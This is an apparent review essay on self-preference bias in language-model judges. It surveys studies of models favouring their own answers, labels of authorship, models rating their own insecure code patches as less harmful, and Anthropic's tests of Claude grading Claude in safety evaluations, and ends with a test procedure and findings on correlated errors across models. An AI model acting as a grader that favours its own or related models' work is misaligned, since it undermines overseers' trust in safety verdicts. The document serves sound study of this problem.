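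On maths, 96.6% of Qwen2.5-72B's votes for itself went to correct answers. But when its answer was wrong, it still voted for itself 86% of the time on maths and 73% of the time on the factual questions. Both results are possible because a strong model is rarely wrong. A model that gets 95 of 100 questions right and always votes for itself has a legitimate ratio (the share of its self-votes that go to correct answers) of 95% and a harmful propensity (how often it votes for itself when it is wrong) of 100%. The harmful propensity matters more for re-asking, since a tester usually re-asks about a claim that already looks wrong.

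Judges that were better at a task were also better at marking it, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90 across the three tasks. They also voted for their own answers more often, and Chen and colleagues conclude that much of this preference is deserved. But the harmful rate also rose with ability, clearly on maths and facts and more weakly on code. Chen and colleagues interpret this as overconfidence, and report that judges favoured their own wrong answers less when they reasoned at length before giving a verdict.

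Using ground truth controls for quality but not for difficulty. The harmful rate includes only questions the judge got wrong, so it reflects both favouritism and guessing.

### Marks from third parties

Many tasks have no answer key, so *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) uses third-party judges to control for the quality of the answers. Without this control, a model could seem biased merely because it writes well. The paper still finds a bias, which extends to other models that share the model's developer or lineage.

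*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, uses a simple measure of the same kind. Several models rank the same set of answers, with 1 as the best rank, and for each answer

D = (average rank from the other judges) − (rank from the model that wrote it)

If the other judges rank an answer third on average and the model that wrote it ranks it first, D is 2. All the judges rank the same answer, so its quality cancels out. A model that writes poor answers can still have a high D if it ranks them higher than the other judges do.

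*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026) applied the same logic to image captions. Twelve models each captioned 4,500 images and then scored all the captions, which gave about 1.3 million scores. Koyama and colleagues put the scores on a common scale to adjust for strict and lenient judges. Then, for each model's captions, they measured how many standard deviations each judge's score was from the judges' average. All twelve models scored their own captions above that average.

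The largest deviation, 3.02 for InternVL2.5-8B, is close to the highest value possible with twelve judges. The deviation measures how unusual a judge's score is, not how many points the judge adds, so even a small difference will produce a large deviation if the other eleven judges agree closely.

Koyama and colleagues also found that models within some families favoured one another's captions. For example, LLaVA-1.5 favoured captions by other LLaVA models. They suggest that shared components and training data may explain this. They recommend combining several judges, which reduced the bias and kept the scores about as close to human scores as before. *Who Judges Matters* (2026), a study of judging panels, lists other work with similar results, including a study in which judges favoured models that behave like them.

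Using third-party marks to control for quality doesn't rule out the difficulty confound. A judge that can't tell good answers from bad ones will give its own poor answer an average mark. More discerning judges will give the same answer a lower mark, so the first judge will appear to favour itself.

### Another model's wrong answer

Roytburg and colleagues set out to remove the difficulty confound. Their definitions start from s, the probability that a judge votes for its own answer over a rival's. They read s from the probabilities the judge gives to each possible vote and average it over both orders. Then:

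- Self-preference is the average of s over all questions.
- Accuracy is the share of questions on which the judge's own answer really is the better one.
- Bias is self-preference minus accuracy.
- Illegitimate self-preference, I, is the average of s over only those questions on which the judge's own answer is the worse one.

If L is the average of s on the remaining questions, where the judge's own answer is better, the bias splits into two parts:

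bias = (1 − accuracy) × I − accuracy × (1 − L)

Suppose a judge has the better answer on 60 of 100 questions and votes for it 90% of the time. On the other 40 questions, it votes for its own worse answer half the time. Its self-preference is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74, so its bias is 0.74 − 0.60 = 0.14. This equals the 0.20 of undeserved votes for its worse answers minus the 0.06 of better answers it failed to vote for. A judge that often overlooks its own good answers could therefore have a bias of zero while still favouring its bad ones. For this reason, Roytburg and colleagues concentrate on I.

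A judge that tosses a coin has an I of 50% without favouring anything. To find out how much of I is favouritism, they replace the judge's answer with a proxy, an answer by another model that also lost to the same rival. The judge then compares the proxy with the rival's answer, and for each question they calculate

Δ = s(own answer against rival) − s(proxy against rival)

The judge has no answer of its own in the second comparison, so its votes for the proxy can't come from self-preference. If guessing explains everything, Δ averages zero. The method averages over the proxies if several are available, and uses a paired t-test to check whether the average Δ is above zero.

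They applied this to the experiments of Chen and colleagues, to the 2024 news summaries, to the setup of Mahbub and Feng, and to a 2025 study of open-ended tasks. This gave them nine datasets and 16 models. Here are two of their judges on MMLU, where the rate for the proxies follows by subtraction:

| Judge | Votes for its own wrong answer | Votes for a proxy's wrong answer | Difference | Cases |
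|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.5% | 35.2% | 0.3 points | 145 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 62.0% | 42.7% | 19.3 points | 50 |

Llama chose a wrong answer over a right one more than a third of the time, but whether the wrong answer was its own made little difference. The gap is well within chance (p = 0.418). Qwen also often chose other models' wrong answers over right ones, but it chose its own wrong answers considerably more often. That difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.0001), even with only 50 cases.

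The control makes the most difference when the rival is Llama 3.2 1B. Qwen chose its own wrong answer over Llama's 99.6% of the time, but it also chose the proxies' wrong answers over Llama's about 87% of the time. It seems to have been voting mostly against the small model's answers. The remaining difference of about 12 points is within the range of its differences against the other rivals, 9.5 to 33.6 points.

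Over 37,448 comparisons, Roytburg and colleagues report that only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control. This figure is an average over very different judges, so it doesn't mean that each one kept about a tenth of its self-preference. It closely matches what remains after a simple average of the relative reductions in their summary table, excluding the news summaries. Some judges favoured the proxies over their own answers, so their reductions are above 100% and offset those of judges that still preferred their own answers. Qwen2.5-72B kept 31% of its original rate on MMLU, while Llama 3.2 3B went from 18.7% to −12.6 points.

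### How well the control works

When a task had no answer key, Roytburg and colleagues used other models to decide which answer was worse. For open-ended tasks, they took the majority vote of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Any two of these agreed moderately well, with a kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.60 to 0.68. For the news summaries, they used GPT-5. None of these models had answers in the comparison, but they may share preferences with some of the judges or have other biases. Roytburg and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend human labels for future work.

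A proxy is also only guaranteed to have lost to the same rival, and it may have lost by a smaller or larger margin than the judge's own answer. This matters most for the news summaries, where the results reversed. On CNN/DailyMail, GPT-4 chose its own worse summary 49.2% of the time, 17.8 points less often than it chose the proxies' losing summaries. Those proxies came from Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hermes 3 405B, which are all newer than GPT-4 and may have written better summaries that still lost. The result weakens the case for self-preference in the 2024 study, but it is poor evidence that GPT-4 is biased against its own summaries.

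Roytburg and colleagues tried to rule out this kind of mismatch. Across judges and datasets, a judge's success rate against its rivals correlated strongly with the average success rate of its proxies (r = 0.85). Leaving out proxies from the judge's own developer changed the results little, so a preference for the judge's family is unlikely to have hidden much self-preference. They also tried using only proxies that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. This check is useful because a judge may vote for a claim it agrees with, whoever wrote it, as Mahbub and Feng suspected.

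The overall results were similar, but some judges' results changed considerably. Averaged over maths, facts and code, Qwen2.5-72B's difference fell from 12.8 to 7.9 points, while Llama 3.3 70B's rose from 4.4 to 13.5. Both stayed positive, so agreement with the answer doesn't seem to explain all of either model's preference.

Another of their arguments is weaker because it relies on entropy, which measures how uncertain a vote is but not which answer it favours. Entropy is highest when a judge gives both options a probability of 50% and zero when it is certain. On questions the judge had got wrong, entropy was much the same whether the judge was comparing its own answer or a proxy's (r = 0.85). They take this as a sign that self-preference doesn't drive the votes. But a judge that gives its own answer 65% in one comparison and a proxy's answer 35% in the other has the same entropy in both,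 even though it clearly favours its own.

They also repeated the test with judges that reasoned before voting, with mixed results. On MMLU, the difference between own and proxy answers shrank for all five judges, from 23.3 to 9.7 points for Llama 3.3 70B. (Their text describes a rise on MMLU, but in the table only the raw rates rose, for four of the five.) On maths, the difference grew for three of the five, from −2.8 to 18.4 points for Qwen2.5-14B. The two sets of results also cover very different numbers of cases, which makes them hard to compare. Letting the judge reason first, as Chen and colleagues recommend, may help with some subjects, but a tester can't rely on it.

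### Judging without any prose

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had models select sentences instead of writing them, so that a judge couldn't recognise an author by style. They gave ten recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same list of 200 single-sentence ideas for a story. Each model picked the 20 it found most useful for a single story, and repeated this 30 times, for a total of 300 selections.

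The selections still reflected the models' tastes. A simple classifier correctly identified which model had made a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. Each model then scored all 300 selections three times from 1 to 7 on originality, coherence and two other qualities, without being told which model had made them.

Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections a higher average score than the others' selections. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also scored Kimi's selections among the highest. Grok 4.3 scored its own selections 0.67 points lower than the others', and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored its own 0.90 points lower.

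To account for quality and strictness together, Chae and colleagues fitted a statistical model of the form

score = constant + β × (1 if the judge made the selection, otherwise 0) + judge + selector + selection

The last three terms control for how strict each judge is, how good each model is at selecting, and how good each selection is. β is the number of extra points a judge gives its own selections after these controls.

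With all ten judges, β was +0.181 and statistically significant. Two of them, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, barely distinguished between selections. On every quality, at least 81% of their scores fell on two neighbouring values. When Chae and colleagues dropped these two judges, β fell to +0.003, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.06.

Two judges could have caused the effect even though they gave nearly everyone the same score and their raw gaps were only +0.04 and −0.08. A likely explanation is again the difficulty confound. If other judges gave these two models' selections low scores, the statistical model would predict low scores from these two judges as well. Their usual scores for their own selections would then look like self-preference.

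Dropping judges after seeing their scores is risky, but Chae and colleagues dropped them for a reason other than self-preference, and a second analysis supports the decision. In that analysis, they kept all ten judges and let β vary from judge to judge. The average was still +0.181, but its confidence interval now ran from −0.08 to 0.44, so it was no longer significant. β varied substantially between judges, with a standard deviation of 0.41 points, so an average near zero is compatible with some judges favouring their own selections and others marking them down.

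Chae and colleagues argue that the result counts against the familiarity explanation, because a model's own selection should be the one it finds most familiar. This is a fair point about the choice of ideas, but it says less about prose. Perplexity depends on the exact words, and here every selection used words from the same list. The experiment fits the idea that removing a model's wording removes most of its leniency, but it doesn't show that judges are impartial towards passages they have written. (When the researchers attached labels stating who had made a selection, the scores did move, as the next section explains.)

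### Pairs of equal quality

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to control for quality by looking only at answers of similar quality. Twenty models answered 100 everyday requests, such as how to clean a showerhead. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which weren't among the twenty, scored each answer out of 10. Yang and colleagues counted two answers to the same request as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25.

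Each model then compared its own answer with the equal ones, in both orders, and they counted a vote for itself only if it chose its own answer both times. From this rate they subtracted a baseline, which is how often the model chose a designated answer both times when neither answer was its own:

bias = rate for its own answers − baseline rate

Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat had the highest bias, 0.741 − 0.434 = 0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, 0.193 − 0.422 = −0.229, so it tended to prefer other models' answers to its own. Eight models significantly favoured their own answers, nine significantly favoured others', and three showed no clear bias.

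Yang and colleagues also tested whether each model could judge at all, by giving it 100 pairs of answers whose scores differed by at least 2.5 points. To pass, a model had to pick the better answer at least 80% of the time. Seven of the twenty failed, and four of these did little better than chance. Of the thirteen that passed, six had a clear bias towards themselves, four had a clear bias against themselves, and three were close to neutral. Yang and colleagues call the six "Machiavellian judges", although the experiment measures only their votes and gives no evidence of strategy.

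The pairs classed as equal may still differ in quality, because GPT-5 and Gemini differed by 0.54 points on average when scoring the same answer, more than twice the 0.25-point threshold that separates equal from unequal pairs. However, human experts agreed with the classification in 79.8% of deliberately difficult cases, and the main conclusions held when Yang and colleagues made the threshold stricter or looser.

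A more serious flaw is that the baseline does not remove general preferences, such as a preference for long answers, although Yang and colleagues intended it to. By their definition, it covers every pair of other models' answers in both directions, so each answer in a pair is the designated one once. A judge with perfectly consistent preferences would therefore score 0.5 on it, whatever those preferences were. Subtracting the baseline corrects for judges that change their vote with the order, but a model that favours long answers and writes them would still appear to favour itself, as would a model that favours familiar text.

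Yang and colleagues also tested a way to reduce the bias. The judge chooses between the two answers five times, once each for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the majority decides. This is meant to keep one overall impression from deciding the verdict. In four models that strongly favored their own answers, the bias fell by 31.5% on average. Most of the gain came from LongCat, whose bias fell by 69.9% to about 0.09, while the other three improved by less than a fifth on average. The models remained about as good at spotting clearly better answers. Asking for reasoning before the verdict sometimes made the bias slightly worse.

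A tester can easily make this change to a prompt, but the evidence for it is limited. It covers only four models, and the paper describes the original procedure as a single vote in one place and as separate scores for each answer in another. The evidence also concerns choices between two answers. A tester who re-asks about a single claim usually has no second answer to compare it with, and nobody has tested whether splitting the verdict helps in that case.

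### Which models and tasks keep a preference

The most detailed evidence on what remains after controlling for difficulty is Roytburg and colleagues' summary table. It covers 54 combinations of judge and dataset, and in 28 of them the judge kept a significant preference for its own worse answers:

| Task | Judges tested | Judges with a significant preference left | Largest difference from proxies |
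|---|---|---|---|
| Maths (MATH500) | 11 | 2 | 20.0 points (Qwen2.5-72B) |
| Factual questions (MMLU) | 11 | 7 | 23.3 points (Llama 3.3 70B) |
| Code (MBPP+) | 11 | 7 | 10.3 points (Qwen2.5-72B) |
| Questions on long passages | 3 | 1 | 6.5 points (Llama 4 Scout) |
| Open-ended requests | 8 | 5 | 22.9 points (Gemma 2 9B) |
| Translation | 3 | 3 | 8.1 points (Gemma 2 9B) |
| Truthfulness | 3 | 3 | 12.3 points (Gemma 2 9B) |
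| News summaries (two datasets) | 2 | 0 | none above zero |

Self-preference was smallest on maths, which makes sense if a judge can check the working whoever wrote it. But the larger Qwen models got so few maths problems wrong that their results rest on between 20 and 28 cases, too few to detect a modest preference. Seven judges kept a preference on code, which is surprising because code can also be checked. That preference was usually below 10 points, and only one point for Llama 3.1 8B. Self-preference was larger on MMLU than on maths or code. Roytburg and colleagues suggest that post-training may lead models to favour certain ways of arguing, which would then influence their votes.

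Larger models generally kept more of their self-preference after the control. On MMLU, the difference for the Qwen models rose with size, from 2.8 points with 3 billion parameters to 10.3, 12.9, 17.1 and 19.3 points with 72 billion. On open-ended requests, it was about zero or slightly negative for the three smallest Qwen models and reached 11.9 points for the one with 32 billion. The trend that Chen and colleagues saw in the harmful rate therefore remains after the control, at least for Qwen. The Llama models follow the same pattern on MMLU, from −12.6 points for the smallest to 23.3 for Llama 3.3 70B.

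Newer models fit this pattern less well. Yang and colleagues found no clear relation between a model's bias and the quality of its answers. DeepSeek-V3 (the March 2025 version) wrote some of the best answers and was close to neutral, while its successor V3.2 had the second-highest bias, 0.226. They also report bias by type of request, but a Qwen3 reasoning model's bias on text generation is 0.86 in one table and 0.336 in another, so these results can't show which types of request produce the most bias.

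A model's preference for its own answers can also vary by task. Llama 3.3 70B had the largest remaining self-preference of any judge on MMLU, but on maths its difference was −3.8 points, which shows no self-preference. On everyday requests, Yang and colleagues measured its bias at −0.151, so it tended to choose other models' answers over its own.

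## Do authorship labels change a model's verdict?

In the second half of their study, Chae and colleagues found that judges scored the same material differently depending on which author the prompt named. A tester who asks a model about its own claim again might write "another model claimed that" to make it clear that the judge has nothing to defend, but this label could change the verdict. In the experiments where self-preference shrank the most, the judge was not told who had written anything.

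### The same selections under two labels

The judges again scored lists of 20 one-sentence story ideas, which the ten models had picked from a shared pool. Chae and colleagues used the blind scores to pair each judge's own selections with selections by other models that the judge had scored about equally. The overall scores in a pair could differ by at most 0.25 points on the seven-point scale, and the scores on each of the four qualities by at most one point. This gave 40 pairs for each judge.

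The judge then scored one selection at a time. The prompt described it either as "your own selection" or as the work of "another language model", without naming a model. Every selection appeared under both labels, so half of the labels were false. With three repetitions, this came to 4,800 evaluations. The judges gave higher scores under "your own selection" on all four qualities:

| Quality | What a high score means | Extra points for "your own selection" |
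|---|---|---|
| Originality | The ideas break from familiar stories | 0.53 |
| Dimensionality | The ideas depend on one another | 0.57 |
| Coherence | The ideas fit one story without contradiction | 0.29 |
| Tellability | The story has a point worth telling | 0.32 |
| Average of the four | | 0.43 |

The real author of a selection hardly affected its score. Selections labelled as the judge's own averaged 4.92 or 4.91, depending on the real author, and those labelled as another model's averaged 4.50 or 4.48. Excluding Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, the two judges behind the apparent self-preference in the blind test, slightly increased the label effect, to 0.47 points.

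Chae and colleagues point out that familiarity can't explain this, because the label changes while the selection stays the same. The false labels worked as well as the true ones, which is less surprising, because a list of stock sentences contains almost nothing that would reveal a wrong label. A long passage in the judge's own style might reveal one.

### Naming another author is not neutral

A gap of 0.43 points could mean that judges are generous to work labelled as their own, harsh to work labelled as someone else's, or both. To separate these, Chae and colleagues compared each labelled score with the score the judge had given without a label. The table shows the average change from the blind score, in points out of 7:

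| Judge | "Your own selection" | "Another language model" |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | +0.131 | −0.523 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.302 | −0.339 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +0.175 | −0.444 |
| Kimi K2.6 | +0.147 | −0.386 |
| Mistral Large 3 | +0.081 | −0.265 |
| Grok 4.3 | +0.126 | −0.195 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.443 | +0.101 (not significant) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.275 | −0.023 (not significant) |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.019 (not significant) | −0.340 |
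| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.192 | −0.384 |

All ten judges gave work higher scores when it was labelled as their own than when it was labelled as another model's. Six raised their scores under the "own" label and lowered them under the "other" label. Claude and DeepSeek only raised scores under the "own" label, and GPT-5.5 only lowered them under the "other" label.

Averaged over the ten judges, the "own" label raised scores by about 0.15 points and the "other" label lowered them by about 0.28. So roughly two thirds of the gap between the two labels comes from judges marking down work credited to someone else. Comparing only these labels would make the judges' favouritism towards their own work look nearly three times as large as it was. For GPT-5.5, the comparison would suggest favouritism of about a third of a point, though that judge showed none.

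The same problem affects re-asking. If a tester pastes a model's claims into a fresh context and credits them to another model, the judge may reject some of them because of the label. The tester would then count those rejections towards the endorsement gap, as if the original conversation had made the model defend the claims. The tester can avoid this error by not naming an author.

The gap between scores under the two labels is more certain than how much of it comes from the "own" label raising scores and how much from the "other" label lowering them. In the sample prompt that Chae and colleagues print, the labelled version also tells the judge that the selection was "made earlier as most useful" for writing a story, but the blind version does not. If this extra detail made judges stricter, the "own" label would seem to raise scores less and the "other" label would seem to lower them more,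 but the gap would stay the same. This may have happened with Llama 4 Maverick, which gave lower scores under both labels, although the researchers attribute that to the model's poor discrimination between selections. Testing a prompt with the extra detail but no author would have settled the matter.

Crediting work to another model doesn't always make a model rate it lower, either. In the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, crediting Gemma's first answer to another model removed Gemma's tendency to stick with that answer but had little effect beyond that.

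### Research proposals

To see whether the effect extends beyond story ideas, Chae and colleagues had the ten models write 90 research proposals. Claude Haiku 4.5, which wasn't a judge, rewrote them all in a uniform style. The researchers then formed 85 pairs of proposals with similar blind scores and repeated the labelled experiment, using a review form with scales from 1 to 10.

The "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 points, novelty by 0.24 and excitement by 0.21. It made no significant difference to expected effectiveness and lowered feasibility by 0.12. The proposal's actual authorship again made no significant difference.

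These effects are much smaller than those for story ideas, and the fall in feasibility is hard to explain as simple favouritism. Chae and colleagues conclude that whether a label raises or lowers scores depends on what the judge is scoring. They leave open whether labels have similar effects on tasks with verifiable answers, where re-asking is most useful.

### Labels on insecure code

Khullar and colleagues ran a labelling test on code and reached what sounds like the opposite conclusion. They planted comments in software projects to induce models to write insecure patches, and kept only the patches that were insecure. Each judge then rated how harmful the patches were, from 0 to 10, in the fresh format. In one prompt they told the judge that it had written the patch, in another that a different model had, and in a third they named no author.

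Each judge's average ratings under the three prompts were typically within half a point of one another, but they fell well below that range when the patch appeared as the model's own earlier output. Khullar and colleagues conclude that authorship implied by the conversation causes the bias and that stated authorship does not reliably produce it.

Most of the apparent conflict with the story experiment disappears once the numbers are on the same scale. A gap of 0.43 on a scale from 1 to 7 is about 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 10. The gap for research proposals is about 0.2 on that scale, which would fall well within the half point that Khullar and colleagues treat as small. They compared labels with the much larger effect of the conversation, whereas Chae and colleagues tested whether labels have any effect at all. An average shift of 0.2 points can be statistically significant and still be unimportant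 next to the shifts that a model's own turn produces.

Even so, labels seem to have mattered more for story ideas than for insecure code, and there are several possible reasons:

- **The task.** An insecure patch contains a flaw that the judge can find, such as a database query that lets an attacker insert commands. There is no right answer to how original a set of story ideas is, so the label has more room to influence the score. Chae and colleagues chose a creative task partly because they expected biases to be easier to detect there.
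- **The wording.** The story prompt told the judge that it had earlier picked these ideas as the most useful. This gives it a previous verdict to be consistent with, as well as an author. The code prompt asked the judge to rate "your action", which does not imply that it had approved of the patch.
- **The range of the ratings.** All the patches were insecure. If a judge already rated most of them near the top of the harm scale, a label crediting them to another model could hardly push the ratings higher.
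- **The models.** The ten judges in the story experiment include several from 2026, while the newest in the code experiment date from August 2025. The gap also varied a lot within the story experiment, from 0.19 points for Llama 4 Maverick to 0.65 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

Neither group tried the other's task, so the evidence doesn't show which of these matters most. Task type alone probably doesn't explain the results, since research proposals are also open-ended and the labels had a small effect on them.

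Chae and colleagues suggest that the verdict depends on whether something marks a text as the judge's own, regardless of whether the judge infers this or the prompt states it. The code experiment counts against this, because placing a patch in the model's own turn shifted the ratings far more than stating that the model had written it.

In the cross-model comparison by Khullar and colleagues, the label apparently changed along with the author. Some of the drop in bias when models judged other models' work could therefore be due to the penalty for work labelled as another author's, though their own labelling test suggests that this part would be small, at least for code.

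### Labels that name a real model

A model's real name gives the judge information about how good the author is, which the label "another language model" does not. Chae and colleagues describe an experiment by Saraf, Boroujeni and colleagues (2025), *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, in which three commercial models judged blog posts written by models. The judges saw the posts with no author named, with the true author named, and in two versions with false authors. The name "Claude" raised scores and the name "Gemini" lowered them.

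The "Claude" label raised scores across the judges, so Claude's apparent self-preference and Gemini's apparent bias against itself could both come from a shared tendency to associate certain models with good writing. That would match *Know Thyself?*, where models often linked good writing to GPT and Claude.

Chae and colleagues also object that differences in the posts' style and quality could have influenced the judges. This objection seems weaker, because comparing the same post under different names should cancel out these differences. The reputation of the names is a bigger problem for measuring a model's attitude to its own work.

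Vaguer labels may also affect a judge's verdict. According to Chae and colleagues, *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) found that judges preferred answers credited to an expert, then a human, then a language model, then an unknown author. If so, telling a judge that the author is unknown is different from not mentioning an author, and may be the least favourable label of the four.

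### Anthropic's tests of Claude

Anthropic uses Claude models to grade the behaviour of other Claude models in its safety tests, so it matters whether Claude favours work credited to Claude. Anthropic has published several tests for this bias in its system cards, the documents it releases with new models to describe their abilities and safety testing.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes two tasks. In one, the model was given benchmark scores for several leading AI models and chose the best model. In the other, it chose its favourite from a group of poems, each attributed to a different AI model. The testers varied which poem went with which name. They also ran control prompts with code names, which hid which entry was supposed to be the model's own. The bias is the increase in the probability that the model chose itself when the prompt used real names instead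 of code names.

When given benchmark scores, Sonnet 4.5 was slightly biased towards itself and Sonnet 4 much more so, while Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 were biased against themselves. On the poems, all four models were significantly more likely to choose the poem labelled with their own name, though Sonnet 4.5 was the least biased. This difference between the tasks fits the idea that labels matter more when there is less to check. However, because the test used real names, the preference could reflect either favouritism or a belief that Claude writes good poetry.

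The test in Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) is closer to the grading that Anthropic relies on. The graders read records of an AI system at work and scored how safely it had behaved. In some records, the system did something unacceptable, such as giving itself extra permissions or misleading the user. The prompt named either Claude or another leading model as the source of the record. All the records actually came from a small Claude model that was not among the graders, so that no grader could recognise its own work.

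Claude Haiku 4.5 clearly favoured records credited to Claude, especially when the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) included a reminder that it was Claude. Sonnet 4.6 did so in three of the four versions of the test. The bias of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 was less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. The only result in the text that seems to concern Mythos Preview is for "a previous version of the model", whose bias was below 0.1 points and not significantly different from zero.

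Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, has no section on such a test. The test appears again in Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. All the records in this version showed unacceptable behaviour. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is the first model since Opus 4.7 with a clear bias, of about 0.1 points out of 10. It calls this "self-recognition bias", although the grader doesn't have to recognise anything, because the prompt names the author.

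The sizes of all these effects are easier to compare on a common scale:

| Test | Reported gap between labels | Converted to a 0–10 scale |
|---|---|---|
| Story ideas, Chae and colleagues | 0.43 on 1–7 | 0.7 |
| Research proposals (overall score), Chae and colleagues | 0.20 on 1–10 | 0.2 |
| Insecure code, Khullar and colleagues | typically within 0.5 on 0–10 | up to about 0.5 |
| Safety of AI behaviour, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, Anthropic | below 0.2 on a ten-point scale | below 0.2 |
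| Safety of AI behaviour, Mythos 5.1, Anthropic | about 0.1 on a ten-point scale | 0.1 |

An average difference of 0.1 points could come from a small shift in every score, which is unlikely to change many verdicts, or from a one-point shift on one record in ten. The second case would matter more for a grader that raises an alarm above a fixed score.

Anthropic is also testing its own product. It designed the prompts, chose the records and has a practical interest in showing that its graders are reliable. Its account of the Mythos Preview test omits the full wording of the prompts and the number of records, so outsiders couldn't repeat the test exactly. However, it has published unfavorable results for its models, including Haiku 4.5 and Mythos 5.1.

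In *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on an earlier system card, the blogger thezvi asked how anyone can trust an evaluation if Claude is always evaluating Claude. thezvi also reports that the commentator Peter Wildeford worried about how much of Claude Opus 4.6's evaluation Anthropic had left to Claude models.

The label tests address only part of this concern, because they change the name but keep the text the same. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic acknowledges that a model may score well just because it reasons like its grader. A grader can share the blind spots of the model it grades regardless of the name in the prompt, and a test with records from a single weaker model would not detect that.

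Anthropic had observed that Opus 4.7 rates work more favourably when told that another instance of Claude produced it. In their story experiment, Chae and colleagues found the same tendency with different material and a label that didn't mention Claude, which makes it less likely that the name's reputation is the whole explanation. They also collected blind scores, whereas Anthropic compared two labels without an unlabelled condition. Relative to the blind scores, Opus 4.7 scored its own work higher but did not reliably mark down anyone else's, at least on story ideas.

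## How should the test be run, and when does it show dishonesty and not inability?

The simplest form of re-asking, like Anthropic's label tests, has no neutral condition to compare with. A model that upholds a claim in one conversation and rejects it in another may have been protecting its own work, but it may also judge everything more harshly in a new conversation, or have guessed both times. A tester needs a separate comparison to check each explanation.

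### The procedure

The steps below extend the code-rating design of Khullar and colleagues.

1. Collect claims that the model made by itself, both true and false, and settle which are which with a test suite, a calculation or an answer key. The true claims show whether the model rejects things indiscriminately.
2. Challenge each claim in the conversation where the model made it, always with the same objection, and ask for a verdict: correct, incorrect or can't tell.
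3. Put the claim in a user message in a fresh context, name no author, and ask for a verdict in the same words. This takes away the earlier conversation and the assistant label.
4. Ask in the same way about claims that another model made in answer to the same questions. If the judge just can't tell right from wrong on this material, it will endorse the other model's false claims about as often as its own.
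5. Have an unrelated model reword the first model's claims, check that each one still makes the same mistake, and ask about the new versions. This removes any advantage from familiar wording.
6. Repeat every request several times, each in a new context, to separate a settled verdict from a lucky draw.
7. Give the same claims to a second model, again without an author, to see whether a reader with different training can spot the error.

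Only the original conversation contains an objection. Kumaran and colleagues found that models give up their answers too readily when contradicted, so the objection probably lowers the endorsement rate in the original conversation and makes the gap between the two conversations look smaller than it is. A tester can measure this effect by rerunning the original conversation with a neutral request in place of the objection.

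Some replies won't contain a verdict. Khullar and colleagues left out cases where a model refused to accept that it had taken a harmful action. In a dispute, the tester should count such replies separately instead of leaving them out, because a model that changes the subject has neither upheld the claim nor given it up.

Repeating a request helps only if the answers are sampled independently. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that a model gets right or wrong together, as it would if they all depended on the same missing knowledge. Independent answers from one model showed no such groups. The groups appeared when all the questions in a run shared a random seed (the number that fixes the software's random choices) or the same worked examples in the prompt. A tester who reuses a seed could therefore mistake its effect for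 a pattern in what the model knows.

Ali traced much of the remaining grouping across 24 models to a preference for certain answer letters, mostly in one very small model. The similar problem in re-asking is a habit of replying "correct", which will show up if half the questions ask whether the claim is wrong.

### When the second judge makes the same mistakes

Models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so checking a model's claims with a second model is a weaker safeguard than it seems, even though the second model isn't judging its own output.

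*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models and three wrong options per question, two models that both got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. On the other, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they picked the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even after controlling for shared companies and architectures. The most capable models are therefore the most likely to share an error, though they are also the ones a tester would most like to use as a second judge.

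Random picking is too low a baseline for how often two models give the same wrong answer, because some wrong options tempt anyone who doesn't know the right one. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for this. They tested 38 models on ten benchmarks and, for each pair, used the other 36 models to estimate how often two wrong answers to a given question coincide. After this correction, shared failure was about 0.14 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, whether or not the two models usually wrote answers with similar meanings.

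A different kind of similarity did help to predict shared failure. Tieman and Markou ran pairs of answers to open-ended prompts through a text compressor, which saves more space when two texts share patterns, and subtracted the savings that came from using the same characters equally often. The model pairs whose answers were most similar had a corrected agreement of 0.167, compared with 0.086 for the least similar. The relationship is modest, but it had the same direction on all ten benchmarks. A tester could use this measure to choose between candidate judges, though even the least similar pairs failed together more often than chance would predict.

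Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied what shared mistakes do to a judge's verdicts. They measure similarity by how far two models agree beyond what their accuracy would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two unrelated models that each get 90% of four-option questions right will agree on about 81% of them, almost always because both are right. If they actually agree on 90%, κ is about 0.46. (The full version uses the probability that each model gives to every option.)

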